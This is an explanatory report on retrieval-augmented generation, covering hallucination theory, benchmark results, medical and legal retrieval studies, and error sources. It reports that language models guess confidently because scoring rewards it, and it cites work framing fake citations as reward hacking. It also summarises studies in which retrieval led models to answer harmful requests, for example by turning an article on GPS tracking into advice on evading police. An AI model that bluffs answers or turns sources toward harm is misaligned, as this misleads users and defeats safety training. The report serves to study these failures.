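# Retrieval-augmented generation against language-model error: what it fixes, what it leaves, and whether fine-tuning can replace it

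## What is retrieval-augmented generation, and which failures is it meant to limit?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method for getting a language model to answer from documents. A program searches a document collection for passages relevant to a user's question and puts them in the prompt, the text the model receives, along with the question. The model then writes its answer from those passages. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (Guruprakash and Krithika, 2026), a review of how different industries use such models, calls RAG "the default pattern for enterprise deployments" where a model must answer questions about documents its vendor never trained on.

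Without retrieval, a language model answers closed-book, using only its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. With source text in the prompt, it answers open-book. Closed-book answering has predictable gaps. Private documents were not in the training data, so a general-purpose model's weights don't contain the refund rule in one company's handbook. They also contain nothing about events after the training cutoff, which was September 2024 for GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025. Less obviously, the model can get rare facts wrong even though the training data may well have contained them. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a test of legal research tools by researchers at Stanford and Yale, gives the example of asking for the year of a court decision. *Brown v. Board of Education* is easy, but for an obscure case the model may produce a realistic-sounding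 year that could be wrong. Closed-book answers also come without sources. If the user asks for one, the model generates the reference the same way it generated the answer, so the reference may not exist.

### Why a model guesses instead of declining

Missing facts would do little harm if the model replied "I don't know", but it often hallucinates instead. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, an explainer for general readers, defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Magesh and colleagues also count false claims that a source supports a statement, and this wider definition is the useful one for systems that cite documents.

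The best-known account of the guessing is *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, which sells language models. The team asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

Part of their explanation is about what a model can learn at all. In pretraining, the long initial phase, a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Spelling and grammar follow patterns, and a model that has seen enough text gets them right. Birthdays follow none. The model can learn that a date belongs after "was born on", but for a person whose birthday the text never mentions, nothing points to one date over another. Kalai and colleagues turn this into an inequality:

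$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong. err_iiv ("is it valid") is the error rate from using the model's own probabilities to sort statements into true and false, when half are valid and half are random errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of plausible valid statements and plausible errors. δ measures how far the model's probabilities stray from those of the training text, and ordinary pretraining keeps it small. For an unseen birthday, the sorting is no better than chance, so err_iiv is about one half. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |V|/|E| is close to zero. The lower bound on err is therefore near 100%.

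They also derive a rule of thumb that, for arbitrary facts of this kind, a pretrained model's hallucination rate should be at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once to estimate how much remained unseen. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the expected error rate on birthday facts is at least 20%. Models seldom get the capitals of countries wrong, since these appear many times in the training data.

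The bound applies to models that have only been pretrained, and it does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by combining a question-and-answer database with a calculator and having it say "I don't know" to everything else. Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to stop confident falsehoods, but the models still guess.

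"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models guess because the tests reward it. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has an expected score of 1/365, while declining to answer scores zero. Of ten influential benchmarks examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit at most. The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. At a threshold of 75%, a mistake loses three points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right.

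*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed successor published in *Nature*, adds measurements. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors, yet o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy. The paper also tests a simple safeguard in which GPT-5 answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The safeguard lowered accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who ranks models by accuracy would reject it. With one point deducted for each wrong answer, however, it raised the score from 0.05 to 0.28.

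This shows that common scoring favours guessing, but not how much of the guessing in commercial models comes from scoring and how much from missing knowledge. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that the 2025 analysis names both causes without separating them by experiment. There is some direct evidence that incentives have an effect. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

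Retrieval addresses missing knowledge by putting relevant text, such as a handbook page, in the prompt, so the model can read an arbitrary fact instead of recalling it. But Kalai and colleagues (2025) point out that retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess, because ordinary scoring still rewards a guess when the search fails to yield a confident answer.

### One question through the pipeline

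Suppose section 7.2 of a retailer's 2026 staff handbook contains this rule: "Customers may return unopened goods for a refund within 30 days of delivery. For opened electronics the limit is 14 days." A shop assistant types: "Customer opened the headphones, wants her money back after three weeks. Do we pay?" The correct answer is no, because the 14-day limit has passed.

Before anyone asks a question, a program cuts the handbook into chunks, which are short stretches of text, often a paragraph or two long, stored and retrieved as single units. It labels each chunk with its edition and section number so that an answer can cite it. Small chunks isolate a rule but can lose the context needed to interpret it. If a cut falls between the two sentences of section 7.2, the chunk with the second sentence gives a 14-day limit without explaining what it applies to. Large chunks keep the context but also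 include irrelevant text.

When the question arrives, the system searches the chunks, usually in one or both of two ways. Keyword search ranks chunks by the words they share with the question. The standard formula, BM25, gives more weight to rare words, adds less for each repetition of a word, and adjusts for chunk length. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), an early comparison of retrieval with a model's own memory, notes that BM25 needs no training. In the example, BM25 matches "opened", which appears in both the question and the handbook, but it can't match the question's "money back" to the handbook's "refund", or "headphones" to "electronics". It is much better at finding exact strings, such as a product code or form number.

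Embedding search, also known as dense retrieval, covers the wording problem. An embedding model, itself a neural network, converts each chunk into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. It converts the question too. The system then compares the question's vector **q** with each chunk's vector **d**, commonly by cosine similarity:

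$$\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{d}) \;=\; \frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\lVert\mathbf{q}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert} \;=\; \frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

The value ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. With vectors of two numbers, a question at (3, 4) and the refund chunk at (4, 3) give 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96, while a chunk about staff parking at (4, −3) gives 0. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, and the system uses an index that finds the nearest ones approximately, without comparing the question with every chunk.

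Cosine similarity measures how close a passage is in meaning to the query, so a passage can score high and still be the wrong one. If the 2023 edition of the handbook is still in the collection, its refund rule will score almost as high as the current rule.

Many systems run both searches and merge the two lists, which is called hybrid retrieval. A reranker, a slower model, may then process the question together with each candidate chunk and score how well they fit. Because it needs the question, it cannot do any of this work in advance, so designers apply it to perhaps fifty candidates and keep the best five.

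A program now assembles the prompt, which typically contains an instruction to answer only from the passages and to say so when they do not contain the answer, then the labelled passages, then the assistant's question. The model, called the reader in this role, writes something like: "No. The limit for opened electronics is 14 days from delivery (Handbook 2026, section 7.2)." The assistant can open section 7.2 and check, which is an improvement over the closed-book answer. But the reader generates the citation word by word like the rest of its text, so unless the system adds a separate check, there is no guarantee that the cited section supports the sentence.

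None of this changes the model's weights. If the retailer extends the limit to 21 days, someone edits the handbook, the program reprocesses that section, and the next answer can use the new rule.

### Where the method came from

Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the term "retrieval-augmented generation" in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They criticized closed-book models because such models cannot easily expand or revise what they hold, offer little insight into how they reach an answer, and may hallucinate.

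They split the December 2018 text of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each and paired a retriever with BART, a text generator of 400 million parameters, tiny by current standards. In one version of the system, the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* is a weighted sum over the top *k* retrieved passages *z*:

$$p(y\mid x)\;\approx\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k} p(z\mid x)\;p(y\mid x,z)$$

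The first factor is the retriever's estimate of how well the passage fits the question, and the second is the generator's probability for the answer given that passage. So an answer scores well if it is likely given passages that the retriever rates highly.

Lewis and colleagues presented RAG as a fine-tuning method. They jointly trained the generator and the part of the retriever that encodes questions, using pairs of questions and answers without labels for the correct passage. They kept the passage vectors fixed. Most current systems skip this joint training and paste the passages into the prompt of a model that somebody else trained. Lewis and colleagues also showed that they could update the information available to the system by replacing the document index, which is still possible in current systems.

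### Fine-tuning, the other way to supply knowledge

Fine-tuning means training an existing model's weights further on chosen data. A company that wants a model to know its handbook could try fine-tuning it on the handbook. One reason to do this is that retrieval adds storage and inference work, and *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) proposes turning retrieved text into a trained memory for that reason.

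Continued pretraining, or unsupervised fine-tuning, trains the model further on next-word prediction, using the raw text of the handbook. Supervised fine-tuning uses labelled examples, such as the question "How long can a customer keep opened electronics?" with the answer "14 days". Developers also use it to teach models to follow instructions, so it can shape the form of answers as well as their content.

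LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a way of doing either with fewer trainable parameters. It freezes each original weight matrix *W* and trains two thin matrices *B* and *A*, so that the model computes with *W* + *BA*. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an inner dimension of 8, this means training 65,536 parameters instead of 16.8 million. Guruprakash and Krithika put the usual reduction at two to three orders of magnitude, with a small loss of quality on the task.

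Fine-tuning a model on facts is easier than getting it to recall them reliably. Fine-tuning can also be combined with retrieval, as in the 2020 system, which was a fine-tuned model with a search index attached.

### Correct, grounded, retrieved

One can check separately whether the shop assistant's answer is correct, whether it is grounded, and whether the search found the passage that holds the answer. A correct answer is true of the world, or in this case of the retailer's current policy. A grounded answer is supported by the passages in the prompt. Retrieval accuracy is the share of questions in a test set for which the search found the right passage. It depends on how many passages the system fetches, since the right one is more likely to be among twenty than among five.

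Evaluators use different instructions to score correctness and groundedness. For correctness, *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) has a judge compare the answer with an authoritative one and ignore whether any retrieved text supports the answer. For groundedness, *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a benchmark built on Canadian case law, has a judge compare an assertion with the retrieved context, without using the authoritative answer, and give 0 for no support, 1 for partial support and 2 for full support. *Measuring the Groundedness of Legal Question-Answering Systems* (2024) separates the two less clearly, since it defines grounding as support from the provided source material but lists factual accuracy among the things its assessment considers.

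The headphones question shows how the checks come apart. Assume that the 2023 edition allowed 30 days for everything.

| Passage the search found | Answer | Correct | Grounded | Right passage found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 edition, section 7.2 | No, the limit is 14 days | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2023 edition, refund section | Yes, the limit is 30 days | No | Yes | No |
| 2026 edition, section on late deliveries | No, the limit is 14 days | Yes | No | No |
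| 2026 edition, section 7.2 | Yes, the limit is 30 days | No | No | Yes |

In the last row, the reader had the right rule but applied the limit for unopened goods. Checking the citation would not expose the error in the 2023 row, because the assistant who looks up the cited section will find that it supports the answer.

Magesh and colleagues found that Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool, had answered from *Casey* and its "undue burden" standard for abortion laws. *Casey* is a real precedent, but the US Supreme Court overruled it in 2022. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) describes this as the typical fault of legal systems with retrieval, which tend to cite real documents that are out of date or incomplete, whereas older tools invented citations outright. This fault also makes vendors' promises hard to interpret. In 2024 LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations",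 and on a narrow reading a working link to an overruled case would satisfy that claim.

Conversely, an answer can be correct without support from the retrieved passages. Lewis and colleagues tested their system on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. When no retrieved passage contained the answer, the system still answered 11.8% of questions correctly. Some of those passages may have held clues; otherwise the model presumably drew on its weights or guessed well. These answers all count toward accuracy, though the user has no passage to check them against.

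Magesh and colleagues call an answer "grounded" only if the retrieved text supports it and it also gives proper citations for its factual claims. They class an answer without proper citations as incomplete, even if everything in it is true.

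## Which errors does retrieval remove, and when does it not help?

How much retrieval can help depends on how often the model is wrong without it. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that models answer without looking anything up. The first version, described in Jackson, Keating and colleagues' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources. The current version, described in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026), leaves out questions that had become too easy. It has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Most models score lower on it than on the first version, so scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

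The benchmark's "hallucination rate" has a special meaning. It covers only the questions that a model did not get right, and gives the share of these on which the model answered wrongly instead of answering in part or declining:

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect}+\text{partial}+\text{not attempted}}$$

A model can therefore know a great deal and still have a high hallucination rate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, on a scale where zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, and LFM3-1.7B is next at 8%. A model that small can't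 hold many facts, so its rate is presumably low because it declines most of the questions.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra guesses far more often than the two Google models. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the model's guessing rate on the benchmark's earlier version was 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor. Other models have also improved since the benchmark's launch. At that time, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025).

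In 2025 OpenAI published two charts that show the effect of adding search to the same model, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. The rate is the share of individual claims that are wrong. The FActScore prompts ask for biographies, some of little-known people, and the two LongFact sets ask for long answers about general concepts and about particular things.

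| Prompts | gpt-5-thinking, browsing off | gpt-5-thinking, browsing on | o3, browsing off | o3, browsing on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact-Concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| LongFact-Objects | 1.4% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| FActScore | 3.7% | 1.0% | 24.2% | 5.7% |

Browsing removed about three quarters of o3's errors on biographies but only a quarter of its errors on concepts. Even without browsing, gpt-5-thinking made fewer errors on biographies than o3 did with it.

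These are OpenAI's tests of its own products, and real use is harder. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong and 4.8% of its answers contained a major error. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rate was roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on three sets of deliberately difficult prompts, but comparing two models doesn't isolate the effect of search.

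### Rare, recent and private facts

The large gain on biographies fits an older finding. Mallen and colleagues found in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) that models recall facts about popular subjects much better than facts about obscure ones, and that retrieval helps most with the obscure ones. On popular subjects, a large model could often answer correctly without retrieval, and a misleading passage could make its answer worse.

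Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, tried to move all facts out of the model's weights. They marked factual spans in the pretraining text, such as names and dates, and trained the model to produce a marker wherever a fact was needed instead of predicting the words in the span. The system uses the model's internal state at the marker as a search vector, fetches the closest entry from an index, and inserts it into the text before the model continues. The index built from Wikipedia alone has about 240 million entries.

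With 360 million parameters, the model scored about as well as OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions. The setup differs from ordinary RAG, which leaves the model's own knowledge in place, and the test favors a model built to look things up. Still, the result suggests that very little of what a model needs to answer such questions has to be in its weights.

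In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) gave five open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters 1,000 harmless questions from MIRAGE, a benchmark for RAG systems. The models got 4% to 10% right without documents and 82% to 92% right when given documents that included the answer. This gain is close to the most that retrieval could add, because the researchers chose the documents, and a real search would sometimes miss the right one.

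For events after the training cutoff, the documents have to supply the facts. Lewis and colleagues tested this in 2020 by changing the document index while keeping the model fixed. They asked who held each of 82 world leadership positions that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. The system named 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly with the 2018 edition of Wikipedia, but only 4% with the 2016 edition. With the 2016 edition, it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, so the gap came from the documents.

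A model is in the same position with private documents, though it may guess some rules correctly, such as a 30-day refund period, because many shops have one. Tests on private documents should therefore include rules an outsider would not expect.

### Five models, ten medical datasets

*When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller gains from retrieval in medicine than earlier work, which reported gains of as much as 18% on medical exam questions. Medicine looks like a good case for retrieval because the literature is large and errors are serious.

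One study tested five open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on ten sets of medical questions, seven with free-text answers and three with multiple choice. Four retrieval methods, including BM25, an embedding model trained on medical searches, and a hybrid of the two, searched four collections: 16.2 million PubMed abstracts, medical textbooks, answers that members of the public posted on Yahoo, and doctors' replies to patients on the site HealthCareMagic. Each model answered with the top five documents and also without retrieval.

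Retrieval usually lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The table gives each model's average over the three sets and, with retrieval on, the range across the four collections.

| Model | No retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 75.7% | 68.6–72.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8% | 77.3–80.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3% | 79.7–81.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.6% | 84.0–84.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.4% | 82.3–86.9% |

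Accuracy fell in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and collection. In the other two, both with Llama-3.1-70B, it rose by half a point or less. The quality of the evidence does not easily explain some of the variation. On questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, textbooks lowered Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy from 89.1% to 81.1%, while Yahoo answers raised it to 91.7%.

For free-text answers, the main measure was ROUGE-L, which scores how much of the wording, in order, an answer shares with a reference answer. The best average gain for any model was 1.18 points, from 13.06 to 14.24, for Llama-3.1-8B with PubMed abstracts. Retrieval clearly helped on one set, BioASQ, where the same model rose from 21.65 to 27.43. This was the largest gain, and it came where the collection matched the questions, which experts write from the PubMed literature.

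Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters far more than the choice of retriever or collection. The multiple-choice results support this, since changing the retriever moved a model's average by about two points at most, while the best and worst models were almost 11 points apart without retrieval. The free-text results support it less well, because all five models scored within 1.3 points of each other, a spread about as large as the largest gain from retrieval. ROUGE-L is also a weak measure of medical correctness, because a right answer in different words can score low.

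The study uses no reranker and leaves out the strongest commercial models, which might use the passages better. Its results therefore cover standard retrieval with open models, the setup many organisations would build first.

### Why the passages did not help

One reason is that the models already knew most of the answers. Suppose a model gets a share *p* of the questions right without retrieval, the passages correct a share *a* of its errors, and they spoil a share *b* of its right answers. The change in accuracy is

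$$\Delta = (1-p)\,a - p\,b$$

When *p* is 83%, close to Qwen2.5-7B's score, correcting a fifth of the errors adds 3.4 points, but spoiling one in twenty of the right answers removes about 4.2, so retrieval lowers the score overall. On the MIRAGE questions, *p* was between 4% and 10%, so there were very few right answers to spoil.

Another reason is that many medical questions need more than a fact. Nourbakhsh and colleagues ran a smaller test with 100 questions about biomedical research, each with the answer yes, no or maybe. They kept only questions for which a language model judged that the passages from every retriever contained enough information. Retrieval with BM25 raised accuracy from 41% to 66% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 41% to 58% for Llama-3.1-8B. The two Qwen models scored three points lower with retrieval than without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance on 100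 questions.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues take this as a sign that models use evidence poorly, though they note that their experiments do not measure evidence use directly. The MIRAGE results suggest a narrower explanation. Models of a similar size did very well when they only had to find the answer in the passage. The medical questions required them to judge what a study's results imply, which is harder even when they have the study.

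Irrelevant text also lowers accuracy. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues mixed 20 unrelated documents into the passages for the same 100 questions, Llama-3.1-70B with BM25 fell from 66% to 26%. Every combination of model and retriever did worse than the same model without retrieval, and many did worse than the one in three expected from random guessing. Indira Saravanan and Fraser saw a similar drop on MIRAGE, where adding distracting documents and limiting the useful ones cut accuracy from 82–92% to 20–33%. That was still well above the closed-book scores, because the models knew so little without the documents.

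Models differ in how much extra text they can handle. In another test by Nourbakhsh and colleagues, Mistral-7B got steadily worse with more than three retrieved documents and reached 51% at 25, while Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B did best with 25 or more. Extra text from sources other than a search can also hurt performance. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 83% to 10% on multiple choice when the prompt contained ten worked examples instead of one.

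Finally, retrieval may fail when a model writes its own search queries but knows too little about the subject to search well. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about MCP, which in AI software stands for Model Context Protocol. A model that doesn't know this might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and get passages about something else.

### Harmful requests

Retrieval by itself also does nothing to stop a model from helping with a harmful request, and it can make the model more likely to help. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, a Bloomberg study by An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions. The models answered first without retrieval, then with five paragraphs that BM25 had found in English Wikipedia. An automated judge, Llama Guard 2, classified each response as safe or unsafe.

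Eight of the eleven models gave markedly more unsafe responses with retrieval. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe responses rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most robust, with very low rates in every setting. Gemma-7B also looked safe, but mainly because it was bad at the task. It declined to answer 22% of a set of harmless questions, even though the passages contained the answers.

Dangerous documents in the search results don't explain most of Llama-3-8B's unsafe responses, since 82% of those responses came with document sets that An and colleagues judged safe. The model gave an unsafe response less often with a safe set (7.9% of the time) than with an unsafe one (31.5%), but 94.7% of the sets were safe.

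An and colleagues read a sample of these cases and found two patterns. In some, the model put harmless information to harmful use, such as turning an article on how police track vehicles by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. In others, it added dangerous details from its weights, although the prompt told it to use only the documents. They suspect, but did not directly test, that safety training does not carry over to prompts that ask the model to summarize sources, because that training mostly uses questions without documents.

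Indira Saravanan and Fraser designed their benchmark to examine this result. They wrote harmful questions whose answers are in Wikipedia and used 346 of them. They chose the documents themselves so that search quality could not affect the outcome. The five models answered with no documents, with documents containing the answer, with documents on the same topic but without the answer, and with random harmless documents.

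Every model's rate of unsafe responses was highest when the documents contained the answer. With those documents, the models accurately answered 41–91% of harmful questions, up from 6–26% without documents. The models were safest with random documents, so prompt length alone doesn't explain the problem. When the documents were on topic but lacked the answer, Gemma, Llama and Ministral had about the same rate of unsafe responses as without documents, or a lower one. The rate was slightly higher for Phi-4 and clearly higher only for Qwen2.5-7B.

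In both studies, the models that were safest without documents were mostly among the safest with them, but safety without documents did not guarantee safety with them. Qwen2.5-7B was the third safest of Indira Saravanan and Fraser's five models without documents and the least safe when given documents containing the answer. The studies differ on how often harmless documents lead to unsafe behaviour, and part of the difference may come from how the documents were labelled. An and colleagues used two language models to decide which documents were unsafe, and these can label an ordinary encyclopedia article safe even if it contains the answer to a harmful question. Indira Saravanan and Fraser would have counted that article among the documents with the answer. They tested five small open models in a single run, and left out commercial models because the questions would have broken the providers'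 terms of service.

They also sorted refusals by the reason the model gave. Without documents, Phi-4 refused to answer a question about a method for causing fatal car accidents because the request was harmful. With random documents, which happened to be about gardening, it refused because they did not mention the subject. A system that refuses only for that second reason may answer once someone adds a document that mentions the subject.

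## Where do the remaining errors come from?

When a system with retrieval answers wrongly, either the search missed the passage holding the answer, or the reader had the passage and still got it wrong. The overall error rate is a weighted average of the two cases:

$$\text{error} = (1-r)\,m + r\,u$$

Here *r* is retrieval accuracy, *m* is the error rate on questions where the search missed the passage, and *u* is the error rate on questions where it found it. If *m* is 0.5 and *u* is 0.01, each additional percentage point of retrieval accuracy lowers the error rate by about half a percentage point, and perfect retrieval would still leave an error rate of *u*.

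### Varying the search and the reader separately

*Legal RAG Bench* (Butler and Butler, 2026) fits this formula well. It uses 4,876 passages from the Criminal Charge Book, a reference work on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, and 100 hard questions, each with a reference answer and one supporting passage. Two readers, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, each answered the questions from the search results of three embedding models in turn. GPT-5.2 also graded the answers, with 99% accuracy by Butler and Butler's own check. An answer had to contain the reference answer to count as correct, so declining counted as an error.

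The table averages the results of the two readers. Its last column applies the formula with *m* = 0.5 and *u* = 0.01, which are illustrative, not measured.

| Embedding model | Retrieval accuracy | Wrong answers | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text Embedding 3 Large (OpenAI) | 52% | 23.5% | 24.5% |
| Gemini Embedding 001 (Google) | 53% | 26% | 24.0% |
| Kanon 2 Embedder (Isaacus) | 86% | 6% | 7.9% |

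The formula accounts for the large difference between the embedding models but not the small one. Google's model found slightly more passages than OpenAI's but led to more errors, though the difference is only 5 answers in 200.

Even if the readers never failed when they had the right passage, *m* could be at most the error rate divided by the share of misses, which is 49%, 55% and 43% for the three models. So after a miss the readers were still right about half the time or more. Butler and Butler point out that a passage other than the labelled one may also answer the question, and the readers presumably know some criminal law.

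Changing the reader affected correctness much less than changing the embedding model. Gemini 3.1 Pro was correct 1.6 points more often than GPT-5.2, which is well within chance, while switching from OpenAI's embedding model to Kanon 2 added 17.5 points. The reader did affect groundedness with the two weaker embedding models, where GPT-5.2 gave grounded answers 9 to 10 points less often than Gemini, but with Kanon 2 there was no detectable difference.

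Butler and Butler classify errors in a fixed order. If the retrieved passages do not support the answer, they call it a hallucination, even if the answer is correct or the search succeeded. If the answer is supported but wrong, they call it a retrieval error when the search missed the labelled passage and a reasoning error when it found it. They check for hallucination first because a lawyer cannot verify an unsupported answer, even a true one. This order affects the totals. When the search misses a rule and the model invents one, they count the error as a hallucination, although better search might have prevented it.

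They conclude that failed searches cause most hallucinations in such systems. Ungrounded answers were indeed less common with Kanon 2 (4%) than with the other two embedding models (8.5% and 13%). But those two found the right passage about as often as each other, so retrieval accuracy can't be the whole explanation.

The authors founded Isaacus, which makes Kanon 2 and sponsored the benchmark. They disclose this and have released the code and data. The design also favors their conclusion. They worded the questions to share as few words as possible with the passages, used a bare pipeline with default settings, and tested embedding models of very different quality but two readers of similar quality. A test with one strong and one weak reader would have found a larger effect from the reader.

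### Is retrieval the bottleneck?

In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) tested retrieval on MultiHop-RAG, a set of questions about 609 news articles in which each answer depends on two to four facts from different articles. They cut the articles into 6,296 chunks and searched them with OpenAI's Text Embedding 3 Large. The top ten chunks contained at least one needed fact for 82% of the 2,255 questions tested, but all the needed facts for only 19%.

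Much of this gap arises because some questions require several facts, and the search must find all of them. If a search finds each fact half the time, independently of the others, it finds both facts for 25% of two-fact questions and all four for 6% of four-fact questions. A retrieval accuracy that counts any relevant passage as a success therefore overstates how often the language model receives every fact it needs.

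Banerjee and colleagues then gave 50 of the questions to three readers and asked them to answer with citations. For the last column of the table, the prompt contained every article with a needed fact, plus 20 others.

| | Top 10 chunks | Top 200 chunks | Needed articles supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with all facts in the prompt | 28% | 90% | 100% |
| GPT-5, correct | 60% | 76% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, correct | 48% | 74% | 82% |
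| Gemini 3 Flash, correct | 44% | 66% | 78% |

So retrieval was the larger problem, but the title overstates this. The readers still got 14% to 22% of questions wrong when they were guaranteed the needed articles, which is more than a third of their error with ten chunks. The comparison is also uneven, as the authors acknowledge, because the search had to cover all 609 articles while the last column involves only about two dozen. With only 50 questions, each is worth two percentage points. A later run with three open-weight readers and 200 questions showed the same ordering, but it also used unequal pools.

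Their second dataset, of questions about scientific papers, gives a fairer comparison because the same 11 papers were available in both conditions. On the 38 answerable questions, five commercial models scored 0.59 to 0.70 out of 1 with all the papers in the prompt. Those scores were 0.05 to 0.13 higher than with retrieved passages, using the better of two ways of presenting them. Removing the search therefore eliminated much less error than remained.

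Estimates of *u* differ across other studies, and much of the difference comes from the reader and the type of question. *IRB* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions, supports the bottleneck view. All the models it tested did well when the top five results contained every needed document, and the strongest ones often declined to answer when the search failed. *VELD-QA* (2026), which tests questions about long documents, compared answers from the three top-ranked pages with answers from exactly the right pages. With the top-ranked pages, the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored 1.9 to 4.2 points lower when the search had found every needed page, and 35 to 39 points lower when it had missed one.

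On the same documents, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19.9 points even when the search had found every needed page. In 87% of these errors, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it. The extra pages seem to have interfered, since both models did better when given only the right pages.

Small readers make cruder errors. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) examined 2,588 failures by models with 360 million to 7 billion parameters. The prompt always contained the answer passage, but most outputs had no meaningful overlap with it. At 7 billion parameters, another 24% were refusals. *SupportChain* (2026), which also studied small readers, found that on two sets of multi-step questions, most wrong answers occurred even though the prompt contained all the needed passages.

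Larger models have trouble with questions that require judgment. In *GeopoliticalQA* (2026), a benchmark built on intelligence reports, BM25 put at least one chunk with cited evidence in the top ten for 93% to 96% of questions. Even when given the right passages directly, the best model, Llama-3.3-70B, gave flawed answers to 28% of factual questions, 47% of those that needed inference, and 70% of those about risk. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026) found a different fault in stronger models that had the correct case report for a rare medical condition. More than 40% of the errors by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 came from doing a different task from the one asked, such as recommending several treatments when the question called for one.

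Improving the search also changes which errors are left. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a system with chunking, embedding search, reranking and a reader, and ran it on 3,108 questions about finance, law and medicine. The system got 832 wrong, and their program traced 29.7% of these errors to chunking, 31.5% to the search, 7.1% to reranking and 32.7% to the reader.

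One chunking error concerned a question about why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage with the answer referred to the Philippines only as "the country", because the cut had separated it from the sentence with the name, so the search ranked the passage too low.

The team then cut the text at sentence boundaries and passed more chunks to the reader. Errors fell to 534, but the number traced to the reader rose slightly, from 272 to 288, so the reader's share rose to 53.9%. The formula predicts this when *r* rises and *u* stays constant.

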